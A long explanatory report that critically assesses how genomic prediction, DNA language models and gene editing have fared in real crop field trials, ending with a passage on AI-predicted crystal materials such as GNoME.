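Half of 0.76 is 0.38. Average yield in these data had a heritability of 0.89, so the accuracy in the breeder's equation would be about 0.4. The earlier example of a two-year breeding cycle assumed an accuracy of 0.5. With 0.4, the advantage over selecting in field trials falls from almost 80% to a little over 40%, which is still well worth having. A programme that trains the model on its own recent lines should do better, at least for the first cycle or two.

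As the number of training series increased, the extended GBLUP levelled off while the neural network kept improving. With six training series, the network outperformed the extended GBLUP in four of seven comparisons. Seven comparisons are too few to settle which method is better, and this result was only for lines. Still, the trend is a good reason to repeat the test with more data.

To predict yields in particular environments, Gogna and colleagues used a smaller set of 54 environments and about 10,000 plants. They described each environment by monthly averages of 27 weather measurements, from October to the following August. Adding the weather and its interaction with the plants' genes raised the prediction score for new hybrids in known environments by up to 23%, from 0.36 to about 0.44. For new hybrids in new environments, the score rose from 0.31 to 0.32.

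Even 0.32 is slightly better than the model would do in practice, because it was given the test season's actual weather up to harvest, which nobody has when choosing seed in the autumn.

The larger neural networks did worse than GBLUP. The tuning software could build networks with over 205 million adjustable weights, about 2,000 for every yield figure in the collection, yet their scores were moderate to low in all four kinds of test. They had the smallest typical error in new environments, which suggests they were fairly good at predicting how high yields would be but poor at ranking the plants, which is what a breeder needs. Gogna and colleagues suspect that the way they fed in the weather data may partly explain the weaker results, so another design might do better.

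Adding a crop growth model, which simulates how wheat develops day by day in a given soil and climate, gave the highest scores for lines and hybrids in known environments. For hybrids, it improved on the weather-based GBLUP by up to 34%. But the researchers had fitted the simulation once to all the data, including the yields they later hid, and they describe the result as an upper limit. They also can't fit it to a plant that nobody has grown. The simulation alone did poorly at predicting environments they had left out.

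### Five years of breeding progress, or twelve

In the result that has attracted the most attention, Gogna and colleagues estimated how much farmers could gain from growing different varieties in different environments. They used the weather-based GBLUP to predict the yields of 675 lines, most of them high-yielding, in each of 117 environments. For each environment, they picked the 10% of lines with the highest predictions and compared them with the 50 lines that had the best average yields, which are roughly the lines breeders would choose now.

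The 50 all-round lines averaged 5.37 quintals (537 kilograms) per hectare above the mean of the 675, and the lines picked for each environment averaged 7.02 above it. The average difference was 1.65 quintals, ranging from 0.18 to 3.86 across environments. Breeding has raised German winter wheat yields by about 0.32 quintals per hectare a year, so the average difference equals about five years of that progress and the largest about 12. On a crop of 100 quintals per hectare, the average gain is under 2%.

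All of these yields are predictions from the same model the researchers used to choose the lines, so the lines it ranked highest were almost bound to come out ahead. GBLUP pulls its estimates towards the mean, which in principle allows for lines that rank highly by luck. But that correction works only if the model describes the interaction between genes and weather correctly, and the researchers didn't check the chosen lines against harvests.

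A more serious problem is that all 117 environments were in the training data, so the exercise shows which lines would have suited past seasons. In the test closest to a farmer's situation, with known plants in new environments, the weather-based model improved on genetic markers alone by only about 2% for hybrids, which was not statistically significant.

The researchers also sorted the environments into nine groups in which the lines responded alike. The groups depended much more on the year than on the location, so a site could change groups from one season to the next. Farmers can choose a variety to suit a sandy soil, but they have to choose it before they know what the spring weather will be. They can probably use only the part of the 1.65 quintals that comes from lasting differences between sites, and the study doesn't separate that part out.

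IPK led the work, and its press release, *AI & big data* (2026), gives only the largest figure for the yield gain. It says that an additional increase of almost four quintals a hectare "was achieved", and quotes the head of breeding research comparing this to up to 12 years of conventional breeding. It leaves out the average of 1.65 and doesn't say that the yields were predicted, so a reader would reasonably conclude that the extra wheat had been harvested. It calls the 23% improvement a maximum, but omits the result for new environments.

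### A contest to predict a new season

Researchers who test a model on their own records can keep adjusting it until the score looks good, even if they try not to. A public contest makes this harder. Genomes to Fields, an American network of maize trials, held its first contest in the winter of 2022–23. Washburn, Varela and colleagues (2024) report the results in *Global Genotype by Environment Prediction Competition*.

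The teams received the yields of 4,683 hybrids in 217 environments from 2014 to 2021. The organisers kept the 2022 yields secret, and the teams had to predict them for 548 hybrids in 26 environments. Only 8% of those hybrids had been in the earlier trials. Each team could submit five attempts and learned only its overall score. Of the 128 teams that registered, 30 submitted a valid entry.

The organisers ranked the teams by their typical error in tonnes per hectare. The winners, from the seed company Corteva, had an error of 2.33 tonnes, on an average yield of about ten. The team in second place had 2.35, and it had used no genetic data at all. It predicted yields from weather, soil and management, so it could not tell apart two hybrids in the same field. (Some genetic information may have crept in indirectly, since the organisers had used a little in preparing the environmental data.)

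A team could do well in this contest by predicting how good a season each site would have. The correlation within each environment is a more useful measure for breeding. The winners again came first on this measure, with 0.357, while three of the top ten teams scored below 0.2. When Washburn and colleagues pooled all the environments before calculating the correlation, the winners' score rose to 0.63, because the pooled figure also reflects how well a team predicted yield differences between sites. Published correlations are hard to compare unless the researchers say whether they pooled environments.

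The Corteva team used machine learning mainly to predict the average yield of each environment, and relied on forms of GBLUP to predict the differences between hybrids. Its correlation within environments stayed at about 0.27 for four attempts, and rose to 0.357 only when the team averaged in a very simple GBLUP with no interactions. The team later concluded that most of its ability to rank the hybrids had probably come from this simple model.

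Deep learning did badly in some cases, but a team that combined it with a crop model came seventh, and the top ten teams' errors differed by no more than about 2% of the average yield. Averaging the top two teams' predictions gave a smaller error than either team's alone. Washburn and colleagues conclude that no single strategy was far superior.

*Integrating Envirotyping and Phenomics for AI-Enabled Multi-Environment Genomic Prediction in Crop Breeding* (2026), a review of work from 2023 to early 2026, reaches roughly the same conclusion. It finds that well-designed statistical models remain hard to beat on moderate-sized or patchy datasets, and that deep learning helps most when datasets are large and combine several kinds of data. It warns that a model that does well on random splits can fail in a new year or at a new site.

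GEFormer, a neural network that takes in daily weather rather than monthly averages, may be an exception to the disappointing results in new environments. The review reports that its advantage was largest for untested plants in untested environments. Another promising approach is to build known biology into a neural network's connections and train it on measurements of the molecules through which genes affect traits. *Biology-informed neural networks learn nonlinear representations from omics data* (2026) reports that this improved genomic prediction, but calls for tests on many more traits and crops.

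Pictures of the growing crop may improve predictions more than a better neural network would. In one wheat study described in the review, with 2,994 lines, camera data from the field explained more of the variation in yield than the markers did, and combining the two worked better still. But breeders have to grow the plants before photographing them, so cameras can make a trial cheaper and more informative but can't replace it, as a prediction from seedling DNA might.

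### DNA language models

All of these methods need yield records. DNA language models are newer and train on DNA sequences alone, which are far more plentiful. They work much like the language models behind chatbots, but with the four letters of DNA instead of words.

In *PlantCAD2*, Zhai, Gokaslan and colleagues (2026) trained a neural network on the genomes of 65 flowering plants. They took stretches of 8,192 DNA letters around the genes, hid about 15% of the letters and trained the network to fill them in from the letters on both sides. Much of a plant genome consists of near-identical repeats, which are easy to fill in, so the network learns little from them. The researchers therefore gave errors in repeats a tenth of the weight of other errors. Training the largest version took 28 days on 64 Nvidia H100 processors.

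Researchers can then use the network to score a mutation without any further training. They hide the letter in question and read off the probability of each alternative. The score is

log(probability of the new letter / probability of the usual letter)

If the network gives the usual letter a probability of 0.90 and the new one 0.01, the score is about −4.5. A strongly negative score suggests that plants with that mutation have tended to die out, so it is probably harmful. Older methods also look for harmful mutations, but they do it by lining up the genomes of many species and finding positions that never change. Plant genomes have so many repeats and rearrangements that they often can't be lined up outside the genes.

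AgroNT, one of several predecessors to PlantCAD2, was trained on 48 species, but it reads DNA in blocks of six letters, so it can't easily score a single-letter change. Another predecessor, PlantCaduceus, was trained on only 16 species and reads DNA one letter at a time, in stretches of 512 letters. According to *Foundation models in plant molecular biology* (2025), PlantCaduceus was three times as sensitive as a standard conservation score at detecting the effects of mutations.

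Most tests of these models check whether they recover what biologists already know about genomes. Zhai and colleagues hid the two-letter signals that mark where a maize gene's coding message is interrupted, and PlantCAD2 correctly restored 91% of them. They also tested whether it could distinguish positions that evolution has conserved from those it hasn't. Given one of each, it picks the conserved one about 73% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Evo 2, a general model about ten times larger and trained on all forms of life, scored 69%.

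PlantCAD2 can also be trained further for other tasks. After training on gene activity measurements from 15 related species, it predicted fairly well which genes are active in a maize leaf. Its estimates of each gene's activity level had a correlation of 0.63 with the measured levels.

A breeder who crosses two maize plants is mostly choosing between different versions of the same genes. When Zhai and colleagues compared versions of the same gene across 26 maize genomes, the smallest PlantCAD2 model had a typical correlation of only 0.14, compared with 0.11 for an ordinary network without the pretraining. The model can tell that one gene is usually more active than another, but it is little help in identifying which parent has the better copy.

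Conservation scores are an even less direct guide to yield. They reflect what has helped plants survive and reproduce over millions of years, which is often not what farmers want. For example, a mutation that stops cereals from scattering their ripe seeds is very harmful in the wild but essential in a crop. The scores also don't measure how many kilograms a mutation adds to or takes from the yield, or in which climate.

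Sendrowski, Bataillon and Ramstein (2025), in *In silico prediction of variant effects*, think that a single model predicting yield directly from DNA sequence is probably out of reach, since yield depends on many genes acting in different tissues and environments. They are optimistic about the more modest aim of narrowing down which mutations to edit, but when they wrote, they knew of no study that had evaluated a breeding pipeline guided by language models. Later, Sun, Wei and colleagues' *A Frozen Plant DNA Language Model* (2026) used PlantCAD2's predictions to rank mutations in melons.

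Breeders might instead use such scores in genomic prediction, by giving more weight to markers where a mutation looks harmful. Sendrowski and colleagues cite earlier studies in which conservation scores showed promise for this. But in *Prioritization of deleterious mutations informs genomic prediction* (2026), a study of common beans, weighting GBLUP by the predicted harm of each mutation reduced prediction ability for yield by 11% in one population and 37% in another, and raised it by less than 1% in a third. The study does report faster progress in simulated breeding, so the approach may still be useful, but the results on real yields are discouraging.

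### Separate archives and few seasons

If the data matter more than the choice of model, more data should improve predictions, and seed companies already have a lot of it in their archives. Each company has good records of its own lines but usually knows little about its rivals' lines, so its model performs worst on the unfamiliar parents that might bring in new genetic variation.

In Germany, researchers have got round this by having a public institute hold the data as a trustee. *Breaking down data silos across companies to train genome-wide predictions* (Lell, Gogna and colleagues, 2025) merged the records of four commercial wheat programmes with those of earlier public projects, covering 12 years and 168 environments. A follow-up study, *Harnessing big data for enhanced genome-wide prediction in winter wheat breeding* (2025), enlarged the collection to 18,000 plants. It tested the model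 on a separate set of varieties from several companies, which is a fairer test than using plants from the same pool as the training plants. Training on all the data improved prediction ability for yield by up to 97% compared with training on a single dataset. The 97% figure is the comparison with the least useful dataset, but none of the separate datasets did as well as the combined one.

The near-doubling is far larger than the gain from any change of model in the studies above. *Large scale wheat data integration improves genomic prediction accuracy* (Jighly, Joukhadar and colleagues, 2026) reports that pooling data internationally also helps.

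Trial data are hard to share. Trials are expensive, and a company that shares its results may be helping its competitors. The data Gogna and colleagues used include one company's records, which are available only on request, after a scientific review and a signed agreement. The researchers also had to reconcile nine different sets of markers from the seven series and identify varieties that appeared under different names. Smaller breeders may lack computers powerful enough for the weather-based GBLUP, which needed up to 200 gigabytes of memory. Cattle breeders in Europe already pool such data, so these obstacles can be overcome, but Gogna and colleagues point out that plant breeders have no comparable agreement on how to describe and record traits.

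Official variety trials are another source. Germany tests about 120 candidates at 35 to 40 sites in every three-year cycle, and only 15 to 20 of them continue to the regional trials used to advise farmers. Gogna and colleagues suggest testing more candidates, each at only some of the sites, and using the model to predict the results at the others. Models are best at this kind of prediction, where both the plants and the environments are known. Acharya and colleagues recommend the same for North Carolina. This approach would let breeders test more lines with the same number of plots, though each line would still need a season in the field.

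Extra plots do little to help with predicting new seasons, which is the hardest problem. Gogna and colleagues had 13,285 plants but only 13 harvests, and described each environment with 297 weather figures. Acharya and colleagues had seven years and 55 weather figures. In both studies the year mattered more than the site, so 30 trials in the same wet summer are closer to one observation of wet weather than to 30. With so few seasons, a model can easily fit a coincidence as if it were a real effect of, say, a warm March.

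Perhaps the best reason to open the archives is that old records are the only way to add several seasons of data at once, since new trials add only one season a year in each region. The old records can be used this way only if the companies have kept seed or DNA from the plants they tested.

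## Field trials of predicted and edited crops

To find out whether they can rely on a model, breeders have to plant what it recommends and weigh the harvest, because old trial records can only show how it would have done in past seasons. Breeders have now done this for genomic prediction in soybeans, maize and wheat. In the most direct comparison, selecting lines by genomic prediction worked at least as well as selecting them from a season of field plots. The evidence for gene editing is weaker. Researchers have reported large yield gains from changing one or a few genes, but hardly any of those gains came from trials that would convince a plant breeder.

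### What a fair field test needs

Thirteen plant breeders, geneticists and biologists proposed five criteria for claims that changing a gene raises yield (Khaipho-Burch, Cooper and colleagues, 2023, *Scale up trials to validate modified crops’ benefits*). Most apply just as well to a variety selected by a model.

One recommendation is to measure yield as farmers do, by the weight of dry grain per hectare (or of dry matter, for roots and tubers). Some researchers instead report longer or wider grains, which don't necessarily raise yield, because the plant may make fewer of them.

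The group also wants trials to cover several plots, places and years. More plots in the same field are not enough, as the usual formula for the reliability of a trial makes clear:

H² = σ²g / (σ²g + σ²ge/e + σ²ε/(re))

H² is the heritability of the varieties' average yields. The variances come from lasting genetic differences (σ²g), genotype-by-environment interaction (σ²ge) and plot-to-plot noise (σ²ε). The trial has r plots of each variety in each of e environments. If the three variances are 1, 1 and 2, four plots of each variety in one field give a heritability of 0.40, while one plot in each of four environments gives 0.57 for the same amount of work. Even unlimited plots in one field in one season could not raise it above 0.50.

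Trials should also grow plants as they would grow on a farm. Breeders have spent a century selecting crops that tolerate crowding, but many small trials space the plants widely, and some researchers measure yield by weighing single plants. A gene that makes a plant taller than its neighbours can raise its yield because the plant shades them. That advantage may vanish when every plant in the field carries the gene, because they all shade each other equally. Plants at the edge of a plot also get extra light, which can distort the result.

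Khaipho-Burch and colleagues want new crops compared with elite, commercially competitive varieties. If a gene raises an old variety's yield from five tonnes a hectare to six, that is a 20% gain, but it is no use to a farmer whose current variety yields eight. The researchers also want control plants that carry everything the laboratory added except the key genetic change. Their last criterion is to check beforehand whether breeders have already worked with the gene for decades, because such a gene is very unlikely to deliver a large gain now.

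### Soybeans in Minnesota

Soybean breeders at the University of Minnesota normally grow new lines in preliminary trials for one season, discard a large share and test the rest for a second season. In *GS4PB*, Ramasubramanian, Wartha and colleagues (2025) tested whether breeders could choose which lines to discard as well with genomic prediction as with field results.

In 2023 the programme grew 932 lines from 105 crosses. The researchers planted each line in two plots at each of two sites, in whichever of three zones suited its ripening time. They read about 1,000 markers in each line and used more detailed DNA readings from 49 of the parents to infer about 32,800 markers. They also adjusted yields for ripening date, because later plants tend to yield more.

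The first test used the 2023 records. Models predicted how the lines in each trial would perform, using only data from the other trials. The better models' predictive ability averaged 0.44 to 0.47, but it ranged from under 0.2 to almost 0.8 between trials. Adding weather data made no difference.

For the central and southern zones, the researchers picked the 20 highest and 20 lowest lines by 2023 field yield, and the 20 highest and 20 lowest by genomic prediction. Seven of the high-yielding lines and 12 of the low-yielding ones appeared in both selections. In 2024 the researchers grew all the selected lines at three sites in each zone, with two replicates, and compared the new yields with the 2023 rankings.

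| Correlation with 2024 yield | Central zone | Southern zone |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2023 field yield | 0.56 | 0.50 |
| Genomic prediction | 0.62 | 0.65 |

Genomic prediction did better in both zones. It also made fewer serious errors, as eight of the lines it had ranked low finished in the top half in 2024, compared with 13 of those with low field yields in 2023. Of the lines it had ranked in the top fifth, 43% in the central zone and 50% in the southern zone finished in the top fifth, compared with the 20% expected from random selection.

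But the top group chosen by genomic prediction did not yield significantly more than the top group chosen on field results, and the two bottom groups did not differ significantly either. Both methods chose some of the same lines, so a difference would have been hard to detect. The clearest evidence for prediction came from the central zone, where its top group yielded significantly more than its bottom group, while the groups chosen on field results did not differ significantly.

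A prediction could beat a measurement because a line's 2023 yield came from only four plots in one season and was strongly affected by chance. The model also uses the yields of the line's relatives, in which the effects of chance partly cancel out.

All 932 lines had been in the field in 2023, so the model could use data from a line's own plots as well as its relatives'. The 2024 results are therefore good evidence that markers help breeders get more information from a trial, but weaker evidence that breeders could do without one. The earlier figure of 0.44 to 0.47 is a better guide for lines with no plots of their own, although even that was for a season already in the model's training data. Choosing only the best and worst lines also raises the correlations, because extremes are easier to tell apart than lines in the middle.

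In line with these results, Ramasubramanian and colleagues suggest that a breeding programme could use fewer field plots by reading the DNA of all its new lines, growing only some of them and predicting how the rest would perform.

### Corteva's maize hybrids

Corteva, the seed company whose team won the maize prediction contest, ran a far larger test. Its Big Breeding Innovation Team, or Big BIT, crossed each of 2,554 maize lines from 35 populations with the same three standard partners, called testers. Farmers sow hybrids, so a breeder mainly wants to know how good a line's offspring are, and using the same testers makes the lines comparable. The company evaluated the resulting 7,662 hybrids across three years and 23 locations.

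According to Science Societies' *The Big BIT maize experiment* (2025), genomic prediction made selection significantly more accurate and consistent for lines with and without their own field records. Predictions for lines without records matter more for saving time, and the Minnesota replanting could not test them. The summary calls the correlations between predictions and field performance "remarkably high" but gives no figures.

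Outsiders can't check the result. The original paper said that Corteva would share the data on reasonable request. *Correction to “The Big BIT maize experiment”* (2026) withdrew that sentence and added that even the peer reviewers had not seen the data, which Corteva regards as trade secrets, and that the public still had no way of requesting them. This hardly matters for Corteva's own purposes, and the company has good reason to want to know how accurate the predictions are, because it runs its breeding on them. But other breeders have to take the size of the benefit on trust, so the result would be a poor basis for dropping an official trial.

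Both trials used a kind of statistical genomic prediction that breeders have been developing since 2001. The Minnesota models are related to GBLUP. The results support that older technology but provide little evidence about DNA language models or other recent generative AI.

### Yearly gains in public breeding programmes

Genomic prediction can help breeders choose among finished lines, but a more ambitious use is to cross young plants on predictions alone, several times over, before any of their descendants are planted in a field. This repeated crossing produced the near-doubling of progress in the breeder's equation. *Results from rapid-cycle recurrent genomic selection in spring bread wheat* (Dreisigacker, Pérez-Rodríguez and colleagues, 2023) describes CIMMYT's attempt to do this with spring wheat.

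The breeders trained a model on 1,609 lines from 14 families and chose 60 of the highest-yielding lines as parents. They crossed these to form cycle 1, read the DNA of the young offspring in a greenhouse, crossed those with the best predicted performance to form cycle 2, and repeated this to form cycle 3. They never updated the model. They then inbred lines from each cycle and grew them for two seasons beside 17 of the original parents, on irrigated land at one site in northern Mexico. Yields are in tonnes per hectare.

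| Generation | Lines | 2020–21 | 2021–22 | Both seasons |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original parents | 17 | 6.11 | 7.65 | 6.88 |
| Cycle 1 | 32 | 7.58 | 7.26 | 7.42 |
| Cycle 2 | 34 | 7.60 | 7.45 | 7.52 |
| Cycle 3 | 35 | 7.73 | 7.73 | 7.73 |

Dreisigacker and colleagues report a gain of 12.3% from the parents to cycle 3. Almost all of it comes from the first season, when the parents yielded only 6.11 tonnes. In the second season the parents yielded 7.65 tonnes and cycle 3 yielded 7.73, which is not a significant difference. The same 17 parents had averaged 7.31 tonnes in the original training trial, so their first-season yield looks unusually low.

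The breeders had also chosen the parents of cycle 1 by field yield. They used genomic prediction to pick parents only in the steps from cycle 1 to cycle 3, which added 0.31 tonnes, or about 4%, over both seasons. That gain was statistically significant and is probably the fairest measure of what the method achieved.

The whole experiment took five years, and Dreisigacker and colleagues report a yearly gain of 0.187 tonnes a hectare, although the sum they print comes to 0.168. They compare this with 0.035 tonnes a year from 50 years of conventional breeding, measured at the same site. If only the 0.31 tonnes counts, the gain over the five years is about 0.06 tonnes a year. This is above the 50-year figure but below the 0.10 tonnes a year that an earlier study found for CIMMYT wheat in well-irrigated international trials. Short bursts of selection also often produce faster gains than breeders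 can sustain.

The work should have taken three and a half years, but the team had to repeat two of the cycles. DNA results have to come back from the laboratory before the plants flower, and wheat grown in pots makes little seed. Selecting for yield alone also changed other traits. Cycle 3 plants flowered nearly three days earlier than the parents. Genetic diversity held steady from cycle 1 to cycle 3, where simulations would suggest a loss, but two rounds may be too few for the loss to show.

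CIMMYT has had similar results in maize. In *Rapid Cycling Genomic Selection in a Multiparental Tropical Maize Population*, yields rose 7.7%, from 8.40 tonnes a hectare in cycle 1 to 9.05 in cycle 4. Over the full four and a half years, that is a gain of 0.14 tonnes a hectare per year, about a third more than the 0.109 that conventional breeding had achieved with tropical hybrids in Africa. The paper reports a gain of 0.100 a year, about the same as conventional breeding, because it counts two cycles' worth of gain over a period that included three.

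Genomic selection may have helped most under drought. *Beat the stress*, a review of maize breeding for the rainfed tropics, reports that eight populations in eastern Africa gained an average of 0.086 tonnes a hectare per cycle. Hybrids from the third cycle yielded 7.3% more under drought than hybrids from conventional breeding. *Empirical Comparison of Tropical Maize Hybrids Selected Through Genomic and Phenotypic Selections* describes another CIMMYT project, in which breeders tested 855 hybrids and used the results to predict the performance of 637 that they had never grown. They then compared the hybrids chosen by each method in the next stage of trials. Dreisigacker and colleagues quote the paper's conclusion that gains under drought were two to four times those reported for conventional selection. The figures for conventional selection come from other researchers' trials, so differences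 in sites and starting material may explain part of the gap.

Rice breeders have less to show so far. The International Rice Research Institute (IRRI) in the Philippines, which bred the first high-yielding semi-dwarf rice, relied for decades on a breeding method that took eight to ten years per cycle. According to *Stochastic simulation to optimize rice breeding at IRRI*, the institute began to change its method only recently, and the gains in that paper are simulated. IRRI's past progress in difficult conditions was slow. *Genetic gains in IRRI’s rice salinity breeding and elite panel development* puts it at 0.1% a year in trials in the Philippines and 0.31% in Bangladesh, and *Genetic Trends Estimation in IRRIs Rice Drought Breeding Program* found 0.13% under drought. Because these rates are so low, even a modest improvement in method could double them.

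AfricaRice, Africa's rice research centre, has also adopted genomic selection. *Genetic progress in rice yield* reports that its breeders have cut their cycle time by more than half through faster inbreeding rather than genomic selection, and the extra yield from genomic selection is still only expected. A broader review of rice, *Accelerated breeding modernization*, says that field validation "remains limited".

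Even when breeders have used genomic prediction for years, its contribution is hard to separate from the effects of other changes they made. CIMMYT routinely calculates predictions for maize and wheat, but each breeder decides how much weight to give them. For reasons like this, *A Comparison of the Adoption of Genomic Selection Across Different Breeding Institutions* finds the effect on yearly yield gains harder to establish for CIMMYT's crops than for dairy cattle. An experiment that compared breeding with and without genomic prediction, starting from the same parents and running for several cycles at several sites, would settle much more than another simulation.

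### Genes that were supposed to raise yield

Genomic prediction works with thousands of small genetic effects and doesn't require researchers to know what any of the genes do. Gene editing and the older technique of adding genes from elsewhere both require them to choose a specific gene. Over the past two decades, many papers have reported that one or a few genes raised the yield of rice, maize, soybeans or tobacco by 10% to 68%, whereas breeders regard an increase of 1% to 5% in a generation as a breakthrough. Khaipho-Burch and colleagues point out that hardly any of these findings have raised yields on farms.

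The best evidence on how often such genes work comes from Corteva, which spent two decades testing 1,671 genes from 47 species in maize. Only 22 did well enough in a first trial to justify another, and only one of those, *zmm28*, gave the improvement the company wanted. Researchers made the gene more active in two elite inbred lines and used them to produce 48 hybrids, which they grew over four years in 58 location-years. The yield gain was about 2%, a little over one year of ordinary progress for American maize, whose yields have been rising by about 1.5% a year.

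Small trials can greatly exaggerate the effect of a gene like that. Suppose yields vary by 10% from plot to plot, and a researcher compares eight plots with the gene against eight without. The standard error of the difference is 10% × √(2/8), or 5%, so only a difference of around 10% or more will be statistically significant. A gene with a true effect of 2% can reach that threshold only if chance adds another eight percentage points. The researcher then publishes a gain of 10%, while others who tested similar genes and found no significant effect don't publish their results. To have an 80% chance of detecting a 2% effect at the same significance level, the researcher would need almost 400 plots with the gene and as many without.

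Khaipho-Burch and colleagues blame the spread of such claims mainly on a lack of field expertise. Molecular biologists often work without breeders or agronomists, and journals send their papers to reviewers with similar backgrounds, who concentrate on the molecular biology. Strict rules on growing genetically modified plants outdoors also make large trials expensive.

A more basic reason to expect little from single genes is that breeders have selected so intensely for yield that any version of a gene with a large benefit in most varieties and places is probably already in today's crops. The Green Revolution is a counterexample, since a few dwarfing genes helped transform wheat and rice. Those genes kept heavily fertilised plants from falling over, which became valuable because farmers were starting to use much more fertiliser. A new practice or climate could make other neglected genes valuable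 in the same way.

The argument also concerns yield in the absence of disease and other stress. A single gene can make a great difference when a particular threat is destroying the crop. *Sub1A*, which breeders moved into popular Asian rice varieties by ordinary crossing, lets rice survive about two weeks under water but does little in fields that never flood. So editing seems more likely to help against a known disease or stress than to raise yield in general.

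### Faster photosynthesis

Photosynthesis is the most plausible exception, because crops capture less than half of the energy they theoretically could. In full sun, a leaf absorbs more light than it can use and protects itself by releasing the excess as heat. When a cloud or another leaf shades it, this protection takes several minutes to switch off, so the leaf wastes light it could use. This happens all day in a dense crop, as leaves pass in and out of shade.

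De Souza and colleagues (2022) engineered soybeans with extra copies of three genes that speed up this switch, and reported seed yields up to 33% higher in field plots in Illinois. Earlier work had used the same approach in tobacco. The researchers chose the genes based on an understanding of photosynthesis, without AI.

Khaipho-Burch and colleagues cite both studies among their examples of large reported increases. A third more seed would be more than six times the upper end of what breeders call a breakthrough. The increase could still be real, because breeders select on the harvest and may have missed a trait they have never been able to select for directly, how quickly a leaf adjusts to shade. But extra sugar in the leaf becomes extra grain only if the plant can fill more pods and has the water and nitrogen to do so. To test the result convincingly, researchers would need to put the genes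 into several elite varieties and grow them at normal density, at many sites and over several seasons, as Corteva did with *zmm28*.

### From an edited cell to a field plot

Before a field trial of an edited plant can begin, technicians have to grow the whole plant from a single edited cell. They start with a piece of tissue, usually from an embryo or leaf, and get the editing machinery into its cells with a bacterium that naturally transfers DNA to plants, or by firing in tiny coated metal particles. They then place the tissue on a gel with plant hormones, where it forms a shapeless lump called a callus, and change the balance of hormones until the callus produces shoots and then roots. Growing the plant this way usually takes months.

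Most cells never take up the editing machinery, and many of those that do never grow into a plant. Some plants carry the edit in only part of their tissue, so their seeds may not inherit it. Time in culture can also cause random mutations. Wheat is harder to edit because it generally has three copies of each gene, and all of them may have to be changed.

The most difficult problem is that varieties differ greatly in their ability to regrow, and many elite ones regrow poorly. In those cases, researchers edit an older variety that regrows easily and move the edit into an elite variety by repeated crossing. Each cross back to the elite parent halves the older variety's average share of the DNA, so the share after n crosses is (1/2)ⁿ⁺¹, or about 6% after three and under 1% after six. The crosses take several generations, and the leftover DNA can easily mask a yield effect of 2% or produce a similar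 one.

Seed is also scarce at this stage. In CIMMYT's wheat trial, the breeders sowed plots of 2.8 by 1.6 metres at 120 kilograms a hectare, which is about 54 grams per plot, or well over 1,000 seeds. A regrown plant in a pot may produce one or two hundred seeds. So the first yield figures for an edited crop tend to come from single plants in a greenhouse, the kind of evidence Khaipho-Burch and colleagues warn against.

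Laboratories are working on easier ways to produce edited plants. Researchers can briefly switch on certain genes that control embryo growth, which helps varieties that are difficult to regrow from tissue culture. Some viruses can also carry editing components into a growing plant, which may avoid tissue culture. How well these methods work still depends on the crop. Until they are routine, models that quickly propose many promising edits will mostly add to the backlog of edits waiting to be made in plants.

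### Companies that choose edits with AI

Several companies are betting that machine learning can choose edits well enough to justify this effort. Inari, in Massachusetts, uses it to design changes to several genes at once in crops such as maize and soybeans. Heritable Agriculture, which began inside Google's parent company Alphabet, applies it to plant genomes more generally. A yield figure in a company's announcement is hard to evaluate unless the company also publishes the sites, seasons, planting density and comparison varieties. Even a journal article may leave outsiders unable to check the data, as with Big BIT.

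The argument for these companies is that they can choose edits better and combine them. Five changes worth 2% each would raise yield by about 10% if their effects added up. Corteva found one such gene in 1,671. If AI made the search ten times as efficient, a company would find one in about 170 and would have to test over 800 to collect five. That would mean regrowing a lot of plants, but it may be feasible for a large firm.

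It is unknown whether AI can improve the odds that much. PlantCAD2 was poor at predicting which version of a gene is more active, and crop editors need to predict which version gives more grain, which is harder. The effects of separate edits may not add up either, since two edits can relieve the same bottleneck. A better approach may be to repair many slightly harmful mutations that breeders have been unable to remove because the mutations sit next to useful genes. This would require more edits per plant, each with an effect too small to measure in the field, so researchers would have to test them together.

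### What has been harvested

Breeders have measured the field yields of soybeans, maize and wheat that genomic prediction helped to choose. They have also tested maize with a more active *zmm28* gene in enough places and years to trust a yield gain of 2%. Claims of larger gains still come from trials with fewer sites or seasons, or from calculations.

Published gains from genomic selection are often calculated rather than measured in the field. *Utility of Ugandan genomic selection cassava breeding populations* reports that root weight rose and disease fell over two rounds of selection, but the figures are average predicted values, which nearly always improve when breeders select on them. Ehoche, Arojju and colleagues (2025), in *Genomic selection shows improved expected genetic gain over phenotypic selection*, estimate that white clover could gain up to 89% more from a scheme that combines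 field and genomic selection. They trained their model on data from New Zealand pastures that cattle had grazed for three years, but calculated the 89% from a formula and have yet to grow the improved clover.

Gogna and colleagues expect matching varieties to environments to produce more wheat, but this is also still a prediction. They could test it fairly cheaply because the lines already exist. Before sowing, they would have to name the lines they expect to do best at each site, then grow them beside the best all-round lines for a few seasons.

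## Predicted materials and the laboratory attempts to make them

Chemists can test a prediction much sooner than wheat breeders can, because mixing and heating powders to make a new compound usually takes a few days and can be done at any time of year. If AI can quickly speed up discovery in any field, it should be able to do so in materials science.

Since 2023, AI models have proposed hundreds of thousands of crystals that should be stable according to calculations. Laboratories have tried to make a selected few and succeeded with between a quarter and two-thirds of them. But chemists already knew many of the resulting compounds, or very similar ones, and most experiments checked only what the product was, not whether it was useful.

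### How software finds a stable crystal

In most searches, software proposes crystal structures, a trained model estimates their energies, and researchers check the most promising ones with DFT and keep those that are stable relative to competing compounds. The best-known search is Google DeepMind's GNoME (graph networks for materials exploration), which Merchant, Batzner and colleagues (2023) described in *Scaling deep learning for materials discovery*.

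A crystal repeats a small block of atoms, the unit cell, in every direction. GNoME's software proposed new crystals partly by taking known ones and replacing some or all of one element's atoms with those of a similar element, which gave over a billion candidates. It also started from chemical formulas alone and tried 100 random arrangements of atoms for each formula that looked promising.

The energy model is a neural network that treats a crystal as a graph, with atoms as points and links between neighbours. Each atom starts with a list of numbers that encodes its element. The network repeatedly updates each atom's numbers using those of its neighbours, then combines all the atoms' numbers into an estimate of the crystal's total energy.

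Merchant and colleagues first trained the network on about 69,000 materials. They ran DFT on the candidates that the network rated stable, added the results to the training data and repeated the process for six rounds. The share of selected structures that passed the DFT check rose from under 6% to over 80%. When the network judged candidates by their formulas alone, the share rose from under 3% to 33%. The network's typical error fell from 21 to 11 millielectronvolts (meV) per atom.

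To see how a proposed material is compared with competing compounds, suppose elements A and B form a known compound, AB, with an energy 500 meV per atom below that of the separate elements. Software then proposes A₃B. The same atoms could instead form a mixture of AB and leftover A. Half of them would be in AB, so the mixture would be 250 meV per atom below the separate elements. If A₃B is 270 meV per atom below them, it is 20 meV lower than the mixture and counts as stable. If it is only 200 meV below, it will tend to break down into AB and A. Chemists call the line through the lowest energies the convex hull, and this less stable A₃B is 50 meV per atom above it.

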